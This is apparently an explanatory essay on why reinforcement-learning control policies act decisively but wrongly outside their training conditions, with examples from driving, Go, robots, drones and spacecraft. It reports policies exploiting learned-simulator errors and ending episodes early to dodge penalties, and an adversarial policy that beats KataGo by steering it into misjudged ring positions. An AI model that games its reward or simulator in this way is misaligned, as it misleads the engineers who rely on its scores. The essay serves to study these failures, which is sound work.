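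Another of their proofs concerns waiting. Suppose two equally likely environments, A and B, look identical. Turning left earns 1 point per step in A and loses 2 in B, turning right loses 2 in A and earns 1 in B, and staying put earns nothing in either. Either turn loses half a point per step on average, so an agent without memory should stay put. But staying put isn't the best action in A or in B, so no combination of the best policies for each environment would include it. An agent with memory could try a turn once and learn from the result, which is sensible if a mistake loses 2 points but not if it wrecks a car. Domain randomization can teach some of the missing caution, because a policy trained in both environments without information about which one it is in would learn to stay put.

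A policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still do badly on average. If keeping up speed over a shiny patch earns 1 point in 99 environments out of 100 and loses 200 in the other one, the policy loses about 1 point on average. That loss never appears in a simulator that contains only the 99.

Many training algorithms reward randomness in the policy, but they don't limit it to the choices where the agent should be unsure. In a series of ten left-or-right choices, for example, the goal might lie at the end of either ten lefts or ten rights. An agent without memory should choose the first direction at random and then stick to it, which succeeds half the time. If it makes a random wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, its success rate per attempt drops to 19%. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar example to prove that methods which add randomness everywhere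 can do almost as badly as acting completely at random.

The evidence outside such constructed problems comes mostly from video games. Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard agent on only 50 levels of Maze, a game with computer-generated levels. Its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of its starting random policy. Their ensemble method, LEEP, avoided this decline. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) describes a system that acts on an ensemble's choice when the members agree and explores when they don't. After training on 200 levels, it solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. The gain suggests agents were failing some mazes by committing to an action when there were grounds for doubt, although exploring is much safer in a maze than in traffic.

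*Beyond Markovian* (2025) extends the argument to language models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The usual training objective lets a model memorise the training answers and gives it no incentive to reconsider them, although models can still learn to do so in practice.

The guessing game is an extreme case because the picture stays the same after a wrong answer. On a road, a failed action usually changes the next observation. If a car brakes on ice and hardly slows, its speed reading is higher than it would be on asphalt, and even a deterministic policy can respond to that reading if training covered anything like it. The theory explains why a policy may not have learned to respond, but it doesn't imply that every real robot will repeat its mistakes.

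### When the best command is full scale

Even a policy with no uncertainty about its surroundings may have good reason to use all the power available. Suppose a car must start from rest and stop 100 m away as quickly as possible, and it can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s². The best plan is to accelerate fully for 50 m, reaching 80 km/h, and then brake fully for 50 m. If the real road allows only 4 m/s² of braking, the car passes its stopping point at 36 km/h. Detecting the error after braking begins would not help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can.

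Engineers call this switching between extremes bang-bang control. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain why it comes up so often in reinforcement learning. They consider a system whose state $s$ changes according to

$$\dot{s} = f(s) + g(s)\,a, \qquad -1 \le a \le 1$$

where $a$ is the command. The system earns a reward $r(s)$ for its state and pays a cost $c(a)$ for its command. A standard result in control theory, Pontryagin's maximum principle, implies that the best command at each moment is the one that maximises $\lambda a - c(a)$. Here $\lambda$ measures how much future reward would change with a slightly larger command. If commands cost nothing, this is a straight line in $a$, and the highest point of a straight line is always at one end.

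The table gives the best command for several values of $\lambda$. If $a$ stands for steering, 1 could be full lock to the left and −1 full lock to the right.

| Value of $\lambda$ | Commands are free | Cost equals the command's size | Cost equals its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When commands carry no penalty, an error that moves $\lambda$ from 0.1 to −0.1 changes the steering from full left to full right. The two options were almost equally good by the policy's calculation, but the command does not show how close the decision was. With a squared penalty, the same error changes the steering by a tenth of the distance from centre to full lock.

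Seyde and colleagues tested how far this applies to trained policies. Such policies usually draw their commands from a normal distribution, which allows any value in the permitted range. The researchers replaced it with a distribution that allowed only the two extremes. Across four training algorithms and a range of simulated tasks, the restricted policies generally performed about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies also drifted towards the extremes on their own, most strongly when controlling a finger that spins an object, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. When the researchers trained new policies to imitate the ordinary ones, those restricted to the extremes did well on every task except a walking humanoid.

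Penalties on large or rapidly changing commands made the policies gentler but lowered the four-legged robot's performance on its original task. In tasks where reward was rare, the ordinary policies with penalties learned to limit their commands and stopped searching for the reward, so they scored zero. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid much of this trade-off by letting the policy learn the task first and then gradually raising a penalty on differences between successive commands. They report far less oscillation, in simulation and on real hardware, without a loss of performance.

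Bang-bang control isn't necessarily fragile. Seyde and colleagues disturbed the simulated sensors with delays, noise and dropped signals, and the extreme-only policies performed about as well as the ordinary ones. They suggest that a robot's inertia smooths out the jumps. But the ordinary policies were often close to bang-bang too, so the comparison is weak evidence about how a gentle policy would have performed. The policies trained with penalties are a better comparison, and they were only slightly more robust. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, obtained a result more favourable to smoothing with a different method, which helped a real four-legged robot handle sudden changes in its target speed.

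*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which concerns a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it, notes that reward maximisation tends to produce bang-bang control and that short simulation steps allow very rapid switching. Training therefore included a low-pass filter to smooth rapid changes in the command. The filter was critical for protecting the laboratory's equipment.

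A smooth policy can still be decisive in the sense used here. If its commands pass through a filter with a time constant of 0.1 seconds, a command for full braking reaches 95% of full strength after 0.3 seconds. The filter stops the brakes from flickering on and off, but a car that brakes fully for two seconds on ice will slide with or without it.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

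Many algorithms choose actions using a value estimate, $Q(s,a)$, which predicts the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. These estimates contain errors, and the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value is overestimated. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most.

Suppose a robot can choose between five actions whose true value is 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, each estimate is right, but the highest of the five averages 1.16. The general formula in *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) reduces in this case to

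$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\right] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, n\, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{n-1}\, dx$$

where $n$ is the number of actions, $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The result is 0.56 for two actions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It also grows in proportion to the errors, so tripling their standard deviation raises the bias for five actions to 3.49.

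Overestimating every action by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when some estimates are more uncertain than others. Suppose the value of slowing down is known to be exactly 1, while five faster manoeuvres are each worth 0 but have estimates with a standard error of 2. Each manoeuvre looks better than slowing down 31% of the time, and at least one does 84% of the time. The robot would therefore usually choose a worse action because its estimate for that action is poor. There are often more ways to keep going than to stop, so an active option is more likely to look best by chance.

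*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with a delayed effect. One action ends the task with a reward of 0. Another leads to a state with many further actions, whose rewards have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. The second route is worse, but an agent that has tried ten of those further actions once each would see a highest reward of about 1.44, and so might take that route.

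In Q-learning, a widely used family of algorithms, the bias can also compound. The algorithm updates each estimate towards the immediate reward plus $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. If taking the maximum adds a bias $b$ at every step, the total excess settles at $\gamma b / (1 - \gamma)$. For $b = 0.1$, this is 9.9 when $\gamma = 0.99$ but only 0.15 when $\gamma = 0.6$. The experiments in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) fit this pattern, since a discount factor of 0.6 prevented overestimation in its test environment. However, a policy trained with such a low factor barely accounts for anything more than a few steps ahead.

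Of the four mechanisms, this one has the strongest mathematical support. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) proves that the expected estimates stay at or above the true values even if the starting errors average zero, and notes that the problem is worse with many actions. *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) reports a direct test that added random noise with an average of zero to the value estimates during training. An algorithm that took the maximum ended up with values above the true optimum, while one that averaged over the actions its policy would take was hardly affected. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, and many policies learn through averages of this kind.

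More data also helps by reducing the variance of the estimates, and *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that the bias shrinks along with it. The simulator supplies this data automatically during training, because an agent that overvalues an action tries it and gets a lower reward than expected, which corrects the estimate. Estimates for states outside the training envelope are not corrected this way, so overestimates there can survive until deployment.

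Engineers can also correct the bias directly. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) keeps several estimates for each action and uses the lowest. With enough estimates, the algorithm underestimates values instead. But using low estimates doesn't fix the lack of doubt described earlier. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the agent that kept repeating its wrong guesses was already using the lower of two estimates.

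### Where the simulator errs in the policy's favour

The same selection effect applies to whole policies. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a decision chosen for its good results on a sample tends to look better on that sample than it really is. For a policy trained in simulation, the simulator takes the place of the sample, and training compares a huge number of possible behaviours.

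Suppose a careful gait for a walking robot scores 10 points both in the simulator and in reality. Another 1,000 reckless gaits would each score 5 points in reality, but their simulator scores are off by random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring reckless gait would get about 11.5 points in the simulator, so training would pick it over the careful one, even though the simulator is right on average and seldom off by more than 4 points. Real training also searches for high scores, whether they come from good gaits or simulator errors, though it doesn't draw gaits independently from a list.

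A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts a robot's next state from its recent states and commands. Engineers can train a policy entirely on these predictions. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) examined a published learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, and also rebuilt it from the released code. Singh trained the rebuilt versions on about 160 seconds of recorded walking.

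Three policies trained in rebuilt simulators seemed to do very well, falling in at most 1 of 512 imagined episodes. But the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when Singh tested them on a model of the robot built by hand in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Singh did not test them on a real robot. The model was at least good enough for the original developers' own policy, which fell in only 1 of 80 episodes.

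These numbers are for the rebuilt simulators, each of which used a single network, and not for the released one. A policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of the episodes in a first trial, and two later policies fell in 37% on average. The policies from the rebuilt simulators had earned more reward in imagination (between 3.79 and 5.13, against 2.07) but did much worse in physics. The reward comparison may not be entirely fair, because only the released simulator subtracts a penalty for uncertainty.

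Singh traced the failures to the recordings. They contained 10,000 time steps and no falls, so the part of the network that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. Even when Singh supplied the true recent history of a robot that was about to fall, the rebuilt simulators predicted the fall in at most 12% of cases. The policies' imagined states and commands were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy from the released simulator.

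Making the simulator more accurate did not reliably produce policies that could walk. Singh fine-tuned 18 copies of the released simulator on data from the MuJoCo model. All 18 predicted held-out motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them mostly failed to walk. The held-out motion came from a competent policy, so accuracy on it was little evidence of how the simulators behaved in the unusual states a policy explores while learning.

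The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and its author worked alone with an old laptop. The small amount of data alone could explain why the rebuilt simulators were poor. But policies trained in a poor simulator would ordinarily perform poorly in it too, and these almost never fell in simulation, as we would expect if they were exploiting its errors. The experiment can't show how often engineers would meet the same problem in a conventional simulator, whose equations at least include gravity and contact with the ground. Conventional simulators contain errors too, and Seyde and colleagues warn that maximising reward may exploit peculiarities of the simulation and the task.

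### What waiting costs

Most driving rewards favour progress or penalise lost time, because a car that never moves is useless. Suppose a car loses 1 point for every second of delay and 100 points for a crash. Slowing down for a shiny patch takes 5 seconds, so it raises the expected score only if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing a crash. In a simulator without ice, that chance is zero. Slowing down loses 5 points every time, so training removes the habit even if the policy had it at the start.

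Discounting discourages waiting even without a time penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 100 points for reaching the destination is worth only 90.4 if it comes ten steps later. Even if stopping for ten steps to get a better look guaranteed success, it would be worthwhile only if the car's chance of success without looking were below about 90%. A policy that always succeeds in its simulator never meets that condition.

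A badly chosen reward can also produce inaction. Four policies that Singh trained in two heavily compressed copies of the ANYmal simulator never fell, because they stood still in response to every command to walk. Singh's preregistered performance measure ranked those simulators third and fourth out of nine. A policy that stands still in all conditions isn't usefully cautious, because it also stops on ground it could cross safely.

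Penalties can also make failing score higher than continuing. If a car loses 1 point per step with 200 steps to go, and a crash loses 100 points and ends the episode, then crashing immediately scores 100 points higher than driving on. Something similar happened in another simulator that Singh built, which penalised uncertain predictions. The penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each episode immediately, and over 2,000 training updates the imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to one.

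### Which mechanisms survive training on real data

The lack of doubt comes from having a limited set of training situations, so using real data doesn't remove it. Ghosh and colleagues note that their theory also covers learning from fixed recordings. *FAR* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in imitation learning, where robots trained on expert demonstrations often repeat the same mistake when they try again because the demonstrations rarely include failures. On six simulated tasks, such as lifting a peg or opening a door, a policy of this kind succeeded on average 47% of the time with one attempt and 59% with up to five. If each new attempt had been as likely to succeed as the first, the second figure would have been about 95%. Part of the shortfall may be because the robot had to continue with whatever it had knocked over or dropped. The policy also chose its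 movements partly at random, but this wasn't enough to prevent repeated failures.

Bang-bang control can also arise on a real robot that learns by reinforcement, if the reward doesn't penalize large commands. Imitation learning doesn't create bang-bang control, but a policy trained that way can copy it, as Seyde and colleagues' student policies did. A policy that imitates careful human drivers would start with gentler commands.

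Overestimation may be worse with recorded data than in a simulator, because the robot can't try an overvalued action and learn from the result. Hao and colleagues say they chose a more conservative method because standard value estimates tend to be too high in the unfamiliar states that follow a failure. Imitation learning without value estimates avoids this problem.

Only exploiting simulator errors requires a simulator, so a robot that learns entirely in the real world can't do it. But a simulator learned from recordings of real machines is still a simulator. If those recordings show only competent walking or driving, as demonstrations usually do, the network has no more examples of failure to learn from than Singh's network had.

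## What happens when trained systems are tested beyond their training conditions?

Researchers who test a system outside its training envelope usually count failures. The count doesn't show whether the system committed firmly to a wrong action or faltered. It also doesn't show how likely the system had estimated success to be. This section covers tests of stunt driving, the board game Go, search-and-rescue robots and small drones. Only the Go and search-and-rescue tests recorded confidence. The driving test recorded how violently the car moved, and the drone tests recorded only success and tracking error.

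### A stunt turn under new conditions

A J-turn is a stunt in which a car reverses at speed, spins 180 degrees and drives forwards in the same direction of travel. Engineers study it as a last resort for when a car is too close to an obstacle for braking to help but still has room to spin clear. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) tests a learned J-turn controller called G-Maneuver.

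G-Maneuver doesn't compute a new command at every moment. It outputs a schedule of five phases (reverse acceleration, reverse steering, counter-steering, forward acceleration and braking), each with a fixed command and a condition that triggers the next phase. Two of these conditions shape the turn most. One is the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and the other is the change in heading at which it starts to counter-steer. Agents built on language models tuned the schedule by revising it after each simulated trial, with the aim of minimising

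$$L = \alpha_1 \psi_{\text{err}} + \alpha_2 c + \alpha_3 j$$

where $\psi_{\text{err}}$ is the error in the final heading, $c$ is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise, $j$ measures jerkiness, and each $\alpha$ is a weight. Nothing in this formula depends directly on grip, and nothing penalises a car that is still sliding when the manoeuvre ends. The developers evaluated the controller on dry asphalt from a single starting state, and reported a success rate of 90.11%.

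Chandra Shekar and colleagues then ran 1,152 trials in CARLA, a driving simulator, with no obstacles or other vehicles. They varied the weather, the wait between placing the car in the scene and starting the manoeuvre, the speed and heading thresholds, the time of day, and how long the simulation ran afterwards. A trial counted as complete if the car turned between 170 and 190 degrees while the controller was active. A complete trial was accepted only if the car had also almost stopped rotating and sliding in the last half second.

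The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), and the researchers accepted 195 of those (16.9% of all trials). It turned too far in 271 trials and not far enough in 666, including 299 in which it turned less than 30 degrees. Within a phase, G-Maneuver gives the same command whether or not the car is turning as planned, so a very small turn is not a sign of hesitation.

The rejected trials were rougher on average. Peak sideways acceleration averaged 21.4 m/s² in rejected trials and 17.0 m/s² in accepted ones, and peak yaw rate (how fast the car rotates) averaged 181 and 150 degrees per second, respectively. These figures measure the car's motion rather than its commands, so they are only indirect evidence of decisiveness. The study has no measure of confidence because the controller doesn't estimate its chance of success.

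### How much of the drop came from unfamiliar conditions?

Chandra Shekar and colleagues attribute almost all of the fall from 90.11% to conditions that training never varied. That is probably too strong. The speed and heading thresholds are part of the controller's own schedule, so changing them alters the controller rather than the road.

| Setting | Trials accepted |
|---|---|
| Steering starts at 6 m/s | 0 to 43.8%, depending on the heading threshold |
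| Steering starts at 10 m/s | 37.5 to 56.2% |
| Steering starts at 14 m/s | 0 to 12.5% |
| Steering starts at 18 m/s | 0 to 2.1% |
| Manoeuvre starts 0.5 s after placement | 0% |
| Manoeuvre starts 2.5 to 6.5 s after placement | 17.0 to 27.1% |
| Clear or cloudy (friction coefficient 0.9) | 20.1% |
| Rain (0.6) | 22.6% |
| Fog (0.85) | 4.9% |

These rates imply that 139 of the 288 trials at 10 m/s succeeded, or 48%. Leaving out the trials that began half a second after placement raises this to 64%, even with the fog trials included. With a suitable speed threshold and a settled car, the controller did much better than 16.9%, though still worse than its reported 90.11%.

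The thresholds also make it harder to compare roughness between rejected and accepted trials. Trials at 14 and 18 m/s make up 59% of the rejected trials but only 7% of the accepted ones. A faster car rotates faster on the same path, so the rejected trials would tend to have higher yaw rates even if unfamiliar conditions had no effect.

Of the physical changes, the starting state had the clearest effect. None of the 288 trials with a half-second wait was acceptable, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A real car is never set down on the road just before a manoeuvre, but it could begin one while still rocking from a bump. Rain brought the lowest grip but a slightly higher acceptance rate than dry weather, so the study doesn't show that slippery roads cause the controller to fail. Fog had by far the lowest acceptance rate, but the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s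 when the manoeuvre began in those trials, so the data can't show whether the fog or the rolling start caused the low rate.

The simulated forces were also physically impossible. Even the accepted trials had an average peak acceleration almost twice what tyres can deliver at a friction coefficient of 0.9, and some runs reached about 4.9 g. When the researchers drove a real Mini Cooper through two J-turns, the peaks were 1.55 and 4.88 m/s², and the body rolled about ten times as much as in the simulator. They suspect the simulated suspension is too stiff.

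The Mini turned 179.3 and 170.7 degrees, within the tolerance both times. But the researchers chose low speeds at which the simulator predicted the turn could succeed, because a failed J-turn can roll a car over. The real tests therefore support the simulator's predictions of success, but its predictions of failure remain untested. A manoeuvre that fails in simulation may still succeed in reality. *Crazyflow* (Schuck, Rath and colleagues, 2026) describes a small real drone that completed a fast circular course, although it crashed in two simulators. Both simulators left out the twisting force that an accelerating rotor exerts on the drone.

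The J-turn study's result about scoring is more secure, because it compares two scores on the same trials. The test software's built-in score measured the heading over the whole run, including the time after the controller had handed back control, and accepted errors of up to 25 degrees. On that score, the best combination was a speed threshold of 18 m/s and a heading threshold of 105 degrees, with a success rate of 54.2%. The same combination was one of the worst under the stricter test, where the car didn't complete a single turn with it. The controlled part of the turn typically ended at 158 degrees, and the car coasted the rest of the way.

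### High confidence in lost positions

KataGo is a program that plays Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them. It learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

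*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained an adversary program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games against KataGo with ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering it into positions that KataGo misjudges.

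For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured the forecasts' error with the logarithmic loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the actual result. A 99% forecast for the wrong player has a loss of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. In the games that the adversary won, KataGo's average loss stayed well above its usual level until about 40 to 50 moves from the end.

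This is direct evidence of misplaced confidence in success, which the J-turn study couldn't provide. It provides little evidence about hesitation, because a Go player normally has to make a move every turn. However, players can pass, and an earlier adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by tricking it into stopping too early. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed as well, ending the game with more points. With a fixed rule against premature passing, KataGo beat this adversary in all 1,000 test games, but the rule didn't stop the later adversary that captured rings.

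### Attack and accident

The adversary's win rate doesn't estimate how often KataGo would fail by accident, because the adversary had thousands of chances in training to find positions that KataGo misjudges, and it could query KataGo's network while choosing its moves. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. The adversary also won much less often against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against, beating Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%.

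The attacks show that a system can perform very well on average and still make the same severe errors repeatedly in situations that were rare in training. Even rare errors matter when many machines are in use. If a driving policy misjudges a situation that arises in one journey in 100,000, a fleet making a million journeys a day will encounter it about ten times a day. KataGo's weakness was also simple enough for people to exploit. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

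The obvious defence is to train the program on the missing positions. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with a ring attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon lost all 50 games against a version using 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the improved program, it won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 visits, with a slightly different ring.

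Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. *Beyond the Board*, a plain-language summary of the work, adds a result for the December 2023 program at a higher search budget.

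| Version of the program | Visits per move | Best ring attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more such training | 65,536 | 27% (*Beyond the Board*) |
| May 2024, still more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
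| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program remained beatable, but the rows don't form a trend because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences helped somewhat, since new attacks often took more computation or won less often when the program searched further. After nine rounds, KataGo beat nearly all attempts by the adversaries it had already faced, but one newly trained adversary won 81% of games against it at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096.

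Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, said the same of attacks that the researchers had named separately. Human players find the differences between the rings subtle and the attack no harder to stop. The program learned to defend against the examples it trained on without learning the general rule that amateurs pick up easily. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same habits seldom creates positions that would expose a shared mistake.

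If this carries over to driving, a policy trained in a simulator with some icy roads could learn to handle those roads but still be unprepared for ice in a bend or under only two wheels. This is speculation, but it is a reason to test on kinds of ice that the training left out.

### Overconfidence that was already there

A test in unfamiliar conditions can also reveal a problem that existed before the conditions changed. *Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues) examines two vision systems for a four-legged search-and-rescue robot. One was a classifier that labeled small image patches as ground, grass, gravel or wood. The other was a segmenter, which marks the pixels belonging to each kind of terrain or object. The study compared simulated images of a disaster arena with photographs of a physical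 version of the same arena.

The terrain classifier correctly labeled 60.4% of the simulated patches and 58.1% of those from real photographs. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.385 to 0.403. Since the classifier was consistently overconfident, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus this gap, or about 99% in simulation and 98% on the photographs.

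Moving to real images therefore explains little of the overconfidence, and the small increase may be due to chance. The thousands of test patches came from only 52 simulated images and 72 photographs, and patches from the same image tend to be similar. When Argüello Ron and colleagues accounted for this, the 95% confidence interval for the change in calibration error ran from −0.022 to +0.059, which includes zero.

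Temperature scaling fitted in simulation worked well on the real photographs, reducing the classifier's calibration error from 0.403 to 0.067. This is a better result than some of the image classifiers in the section on neural-network confidence achieved on heavily damaged images. The correction probably transferred because the classifier's confidence and accuracy had hardly changed between simulation and reality.

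The segmenter's apparent improvement on the real images covers only the pixels it labelled, which made up 1.0% of the photographs, compared with 6.0% in simulation. Accuracy on labelled pixels rose from 54.0% in simulation to 98.5% on the photographs. Calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.035 because the few remaining labels were almost all correct and highly confident. Temperature scaling fitted in simulation raised the real-image calibration error to 0.642 by lowering confidence in labels that were nearly always right.

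This comes closer to hesitation than anything in the J-turn or Go tests, but whether it makes the robot cautious depends on the path planner. If the planner treats unlabelled ground as unknown, the robot may slow down or stop. If it treats unlabelled ground as free of obstacles, the robot will drive decisively across terrain that its vision system did not identify. Argüello Ron and colleagues tested only the vision systems, so they measured confidence and labelling but not movement. The segmenter may also have learned from real images of similar arenas, in which case the missing labels on the photographs can't be clearly attributed to the move from simulation to reality.

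### Policies that coped with the change

Some policies keep working under conditions that their training left out. Schuck and colleagues threw a small drone, a Crazyflie, into the air and, while it was in flight, trained a policy in their simulator to stabilise it before it hit the ground. The training lasted 0.37 seconds and didn't vary the drone's physical properties. This method stabilised the drone in 17 of 20 throws. The researchers then removed one of the propeller guards and fitted a lighter battery, which changed the drone's mass and weight distribution. Policies trained for the original drone stabilised the altered one in 16 of 20 throws.

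The success rate fell only from 85% to 80% after the changes, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval for 16 successes in 20 trials is about 56% to 94%, so the test could easily have missed a moderate loss of reliability. The changes were also modest, and the drone's sensors still worked normally.

Schuck and colleagues tested a larger change in a second set of flights. They trained a policy to follow a looping course, again without varying the drone's properties, and then flew it on a different drone, with a low battery, with a missing guard, and with an extra 11 grams, about a quarter of the drone's weight. The extra weight increased the average tracking error the most, but the policy remained stable and followed the course much better than a conventional controller, whose tracking also got worse.

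Continuous feedback probably explains much of this. If a drone's weight increases by 25% but its rotors produce only enough lift for the original weight, it accelerates downwards at about 2 m/s² and drops a metre in the first second. A policy that receives frequent measurements of the drone's position and speed can respond to the sinking long before then, even without measuring the weight. The policy for the thrown drone updated its commands 500 times a second. G-Maneuver, by contrast, responds to the car's motion only when a threshold triggers the next phase, and it can't adjust its steering within a phase.

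The drone's simulator was also unusually accurate for this task. With a conventional controller, simulated and real positions typically differed by about 1 to 6 cm on four test courses, depending on the course and speed. The training reward also penalised departures from hovering thrust and abrupt changes in command, which discourages the switching between extremes described in the previous section. The tests don't separate these influences, and they can't show that feedback would let a policy cope with a larger change. More thrust helps a heavy drone, for example, only if its motors have power to spare.

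The throws also don't test for caution, because a drone in free fall has no cautious option. If the policy cut the motors or waited for better information, the drone would hit the floor. To prevent that, the policy has to act quickly and firmly under conditions it never trained on.

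## Has this failure occurred in real vehicles and spacecraft?

Investigators have documented something close to this failure in two landers and a robotaxi, and part of it in a self-driving test car. None of the four is a clear example of a trained policy issuing a wrong command, because the landers ran hand-written software and both cars' errors came at least partly from the rules around their neural networks. For hand-written software, the closest equivalent to a training envelope is the set of conditions that engineers simulated while designing and checking it.

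Four questions make the cases comparable. Were the conditions outside those that engineers had used in training or simulation? Did the system have information that contradicted its estimate of the situation? Did it act decisively? Did any runtime monitor respond?

| Case | Outside training or simulation? | Contrary information on board? | Firm action? | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli, Mars lander, 2016 | Yes, it swung harder under its parachute than simulated | Yes, radar echoes from the ground | Yes, it dropped the parachute and shut off its thrusters | A consistency check failed, but the software went on |
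| Hakuto-R Mission 1, Moon lander, 2023 | Yes, a cliff on a route chosen late | Yes, correct altitude readings | Yes, though gently, until the fuel ran out | A filter rejected the correct readings |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | Probably, a person lying just in front of the car | Yes, camera images and wheel slip | Yes, it drove on with a pedestrian underneath | A wheel-speed monitor stopped the car late |
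| Uber test car, 2018 | Partly, a pedestrian away from any crosswalk | Yes, 5.6 seconds of detections | It kept going while its labels changed | The human safety driver was not watching |

### A Mars lander with a negative altitude

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to rehearse a landing on Mars. The lander tracked its orientation by adding up the rotation rates that its gyroscopes measured. It also had a radar, which measured the distance to the ground along the lander's own axis. To turn that distance $r$ into an altitude $h$, the software needed the angle $\theta$ between the axis and the vertical:

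$$h = r \cos\theta$$

Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, summarises the findings of the inquiry board that he chaired. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. For a moment it turned faster than the gyroscopes could measure. The sensor set a flag, and while the flag was set, the software used a constant rotation at the highest measurable rate. This produced an error of about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the lander was almost upside down.

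ESA said the saturation lasted about one second, according to Lakdawalla (2016). An error of 165 degrees in one second implies an assumed rate of roughly 165 degrees per second. The engineers believed the flag would stay up for only 15 milliseconds, which at the same rate would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees.

The error did no harm until the radar came on. The software then multiplied the true distance of 3.7 km by the cosine of 165 degrees, which is −0.97, and got an altitude of about −3.6 km. It compared the radar data with its own motion estimate and found that they disagreed for more than five seconds. It still used the radar data, because the engineers had reasoned that landing without radar was impossible. It also kept the orientation estimate, which nobody had expected to be wrong.

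Each later step followed from the negative altitude. The software released the parachute because the lander's calculated altitude was below the limit for release. It fired the thrusters, then shut them off once the lander's combined potential and kinetic energy fell below a threshold. On Mars, an altitude of −3.6 km contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram of potential energy, which outweighs the kinetic energy of anything slower than about 160 m/s. The thrusters therefore ran for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the lander fell from about 3.7 km and hit the ground at an estimated 540 km/h.

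ESA's simulations only partly covered the swinging. They left out the pulsing of a parachute's area at supersonic speed, which the board found could explain the high rotation rates by itself. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later simulated the same descent with a more detailed model, and a significant number of runs exceeded the sensor's limit, so the swinging was normal for this kind of parachute even though it was abnormal in ESA's simulator. Before the flight, ESA's simulations had produced rates above 150 degrees per second, but the engineers didn't allow enough margin beyond them.

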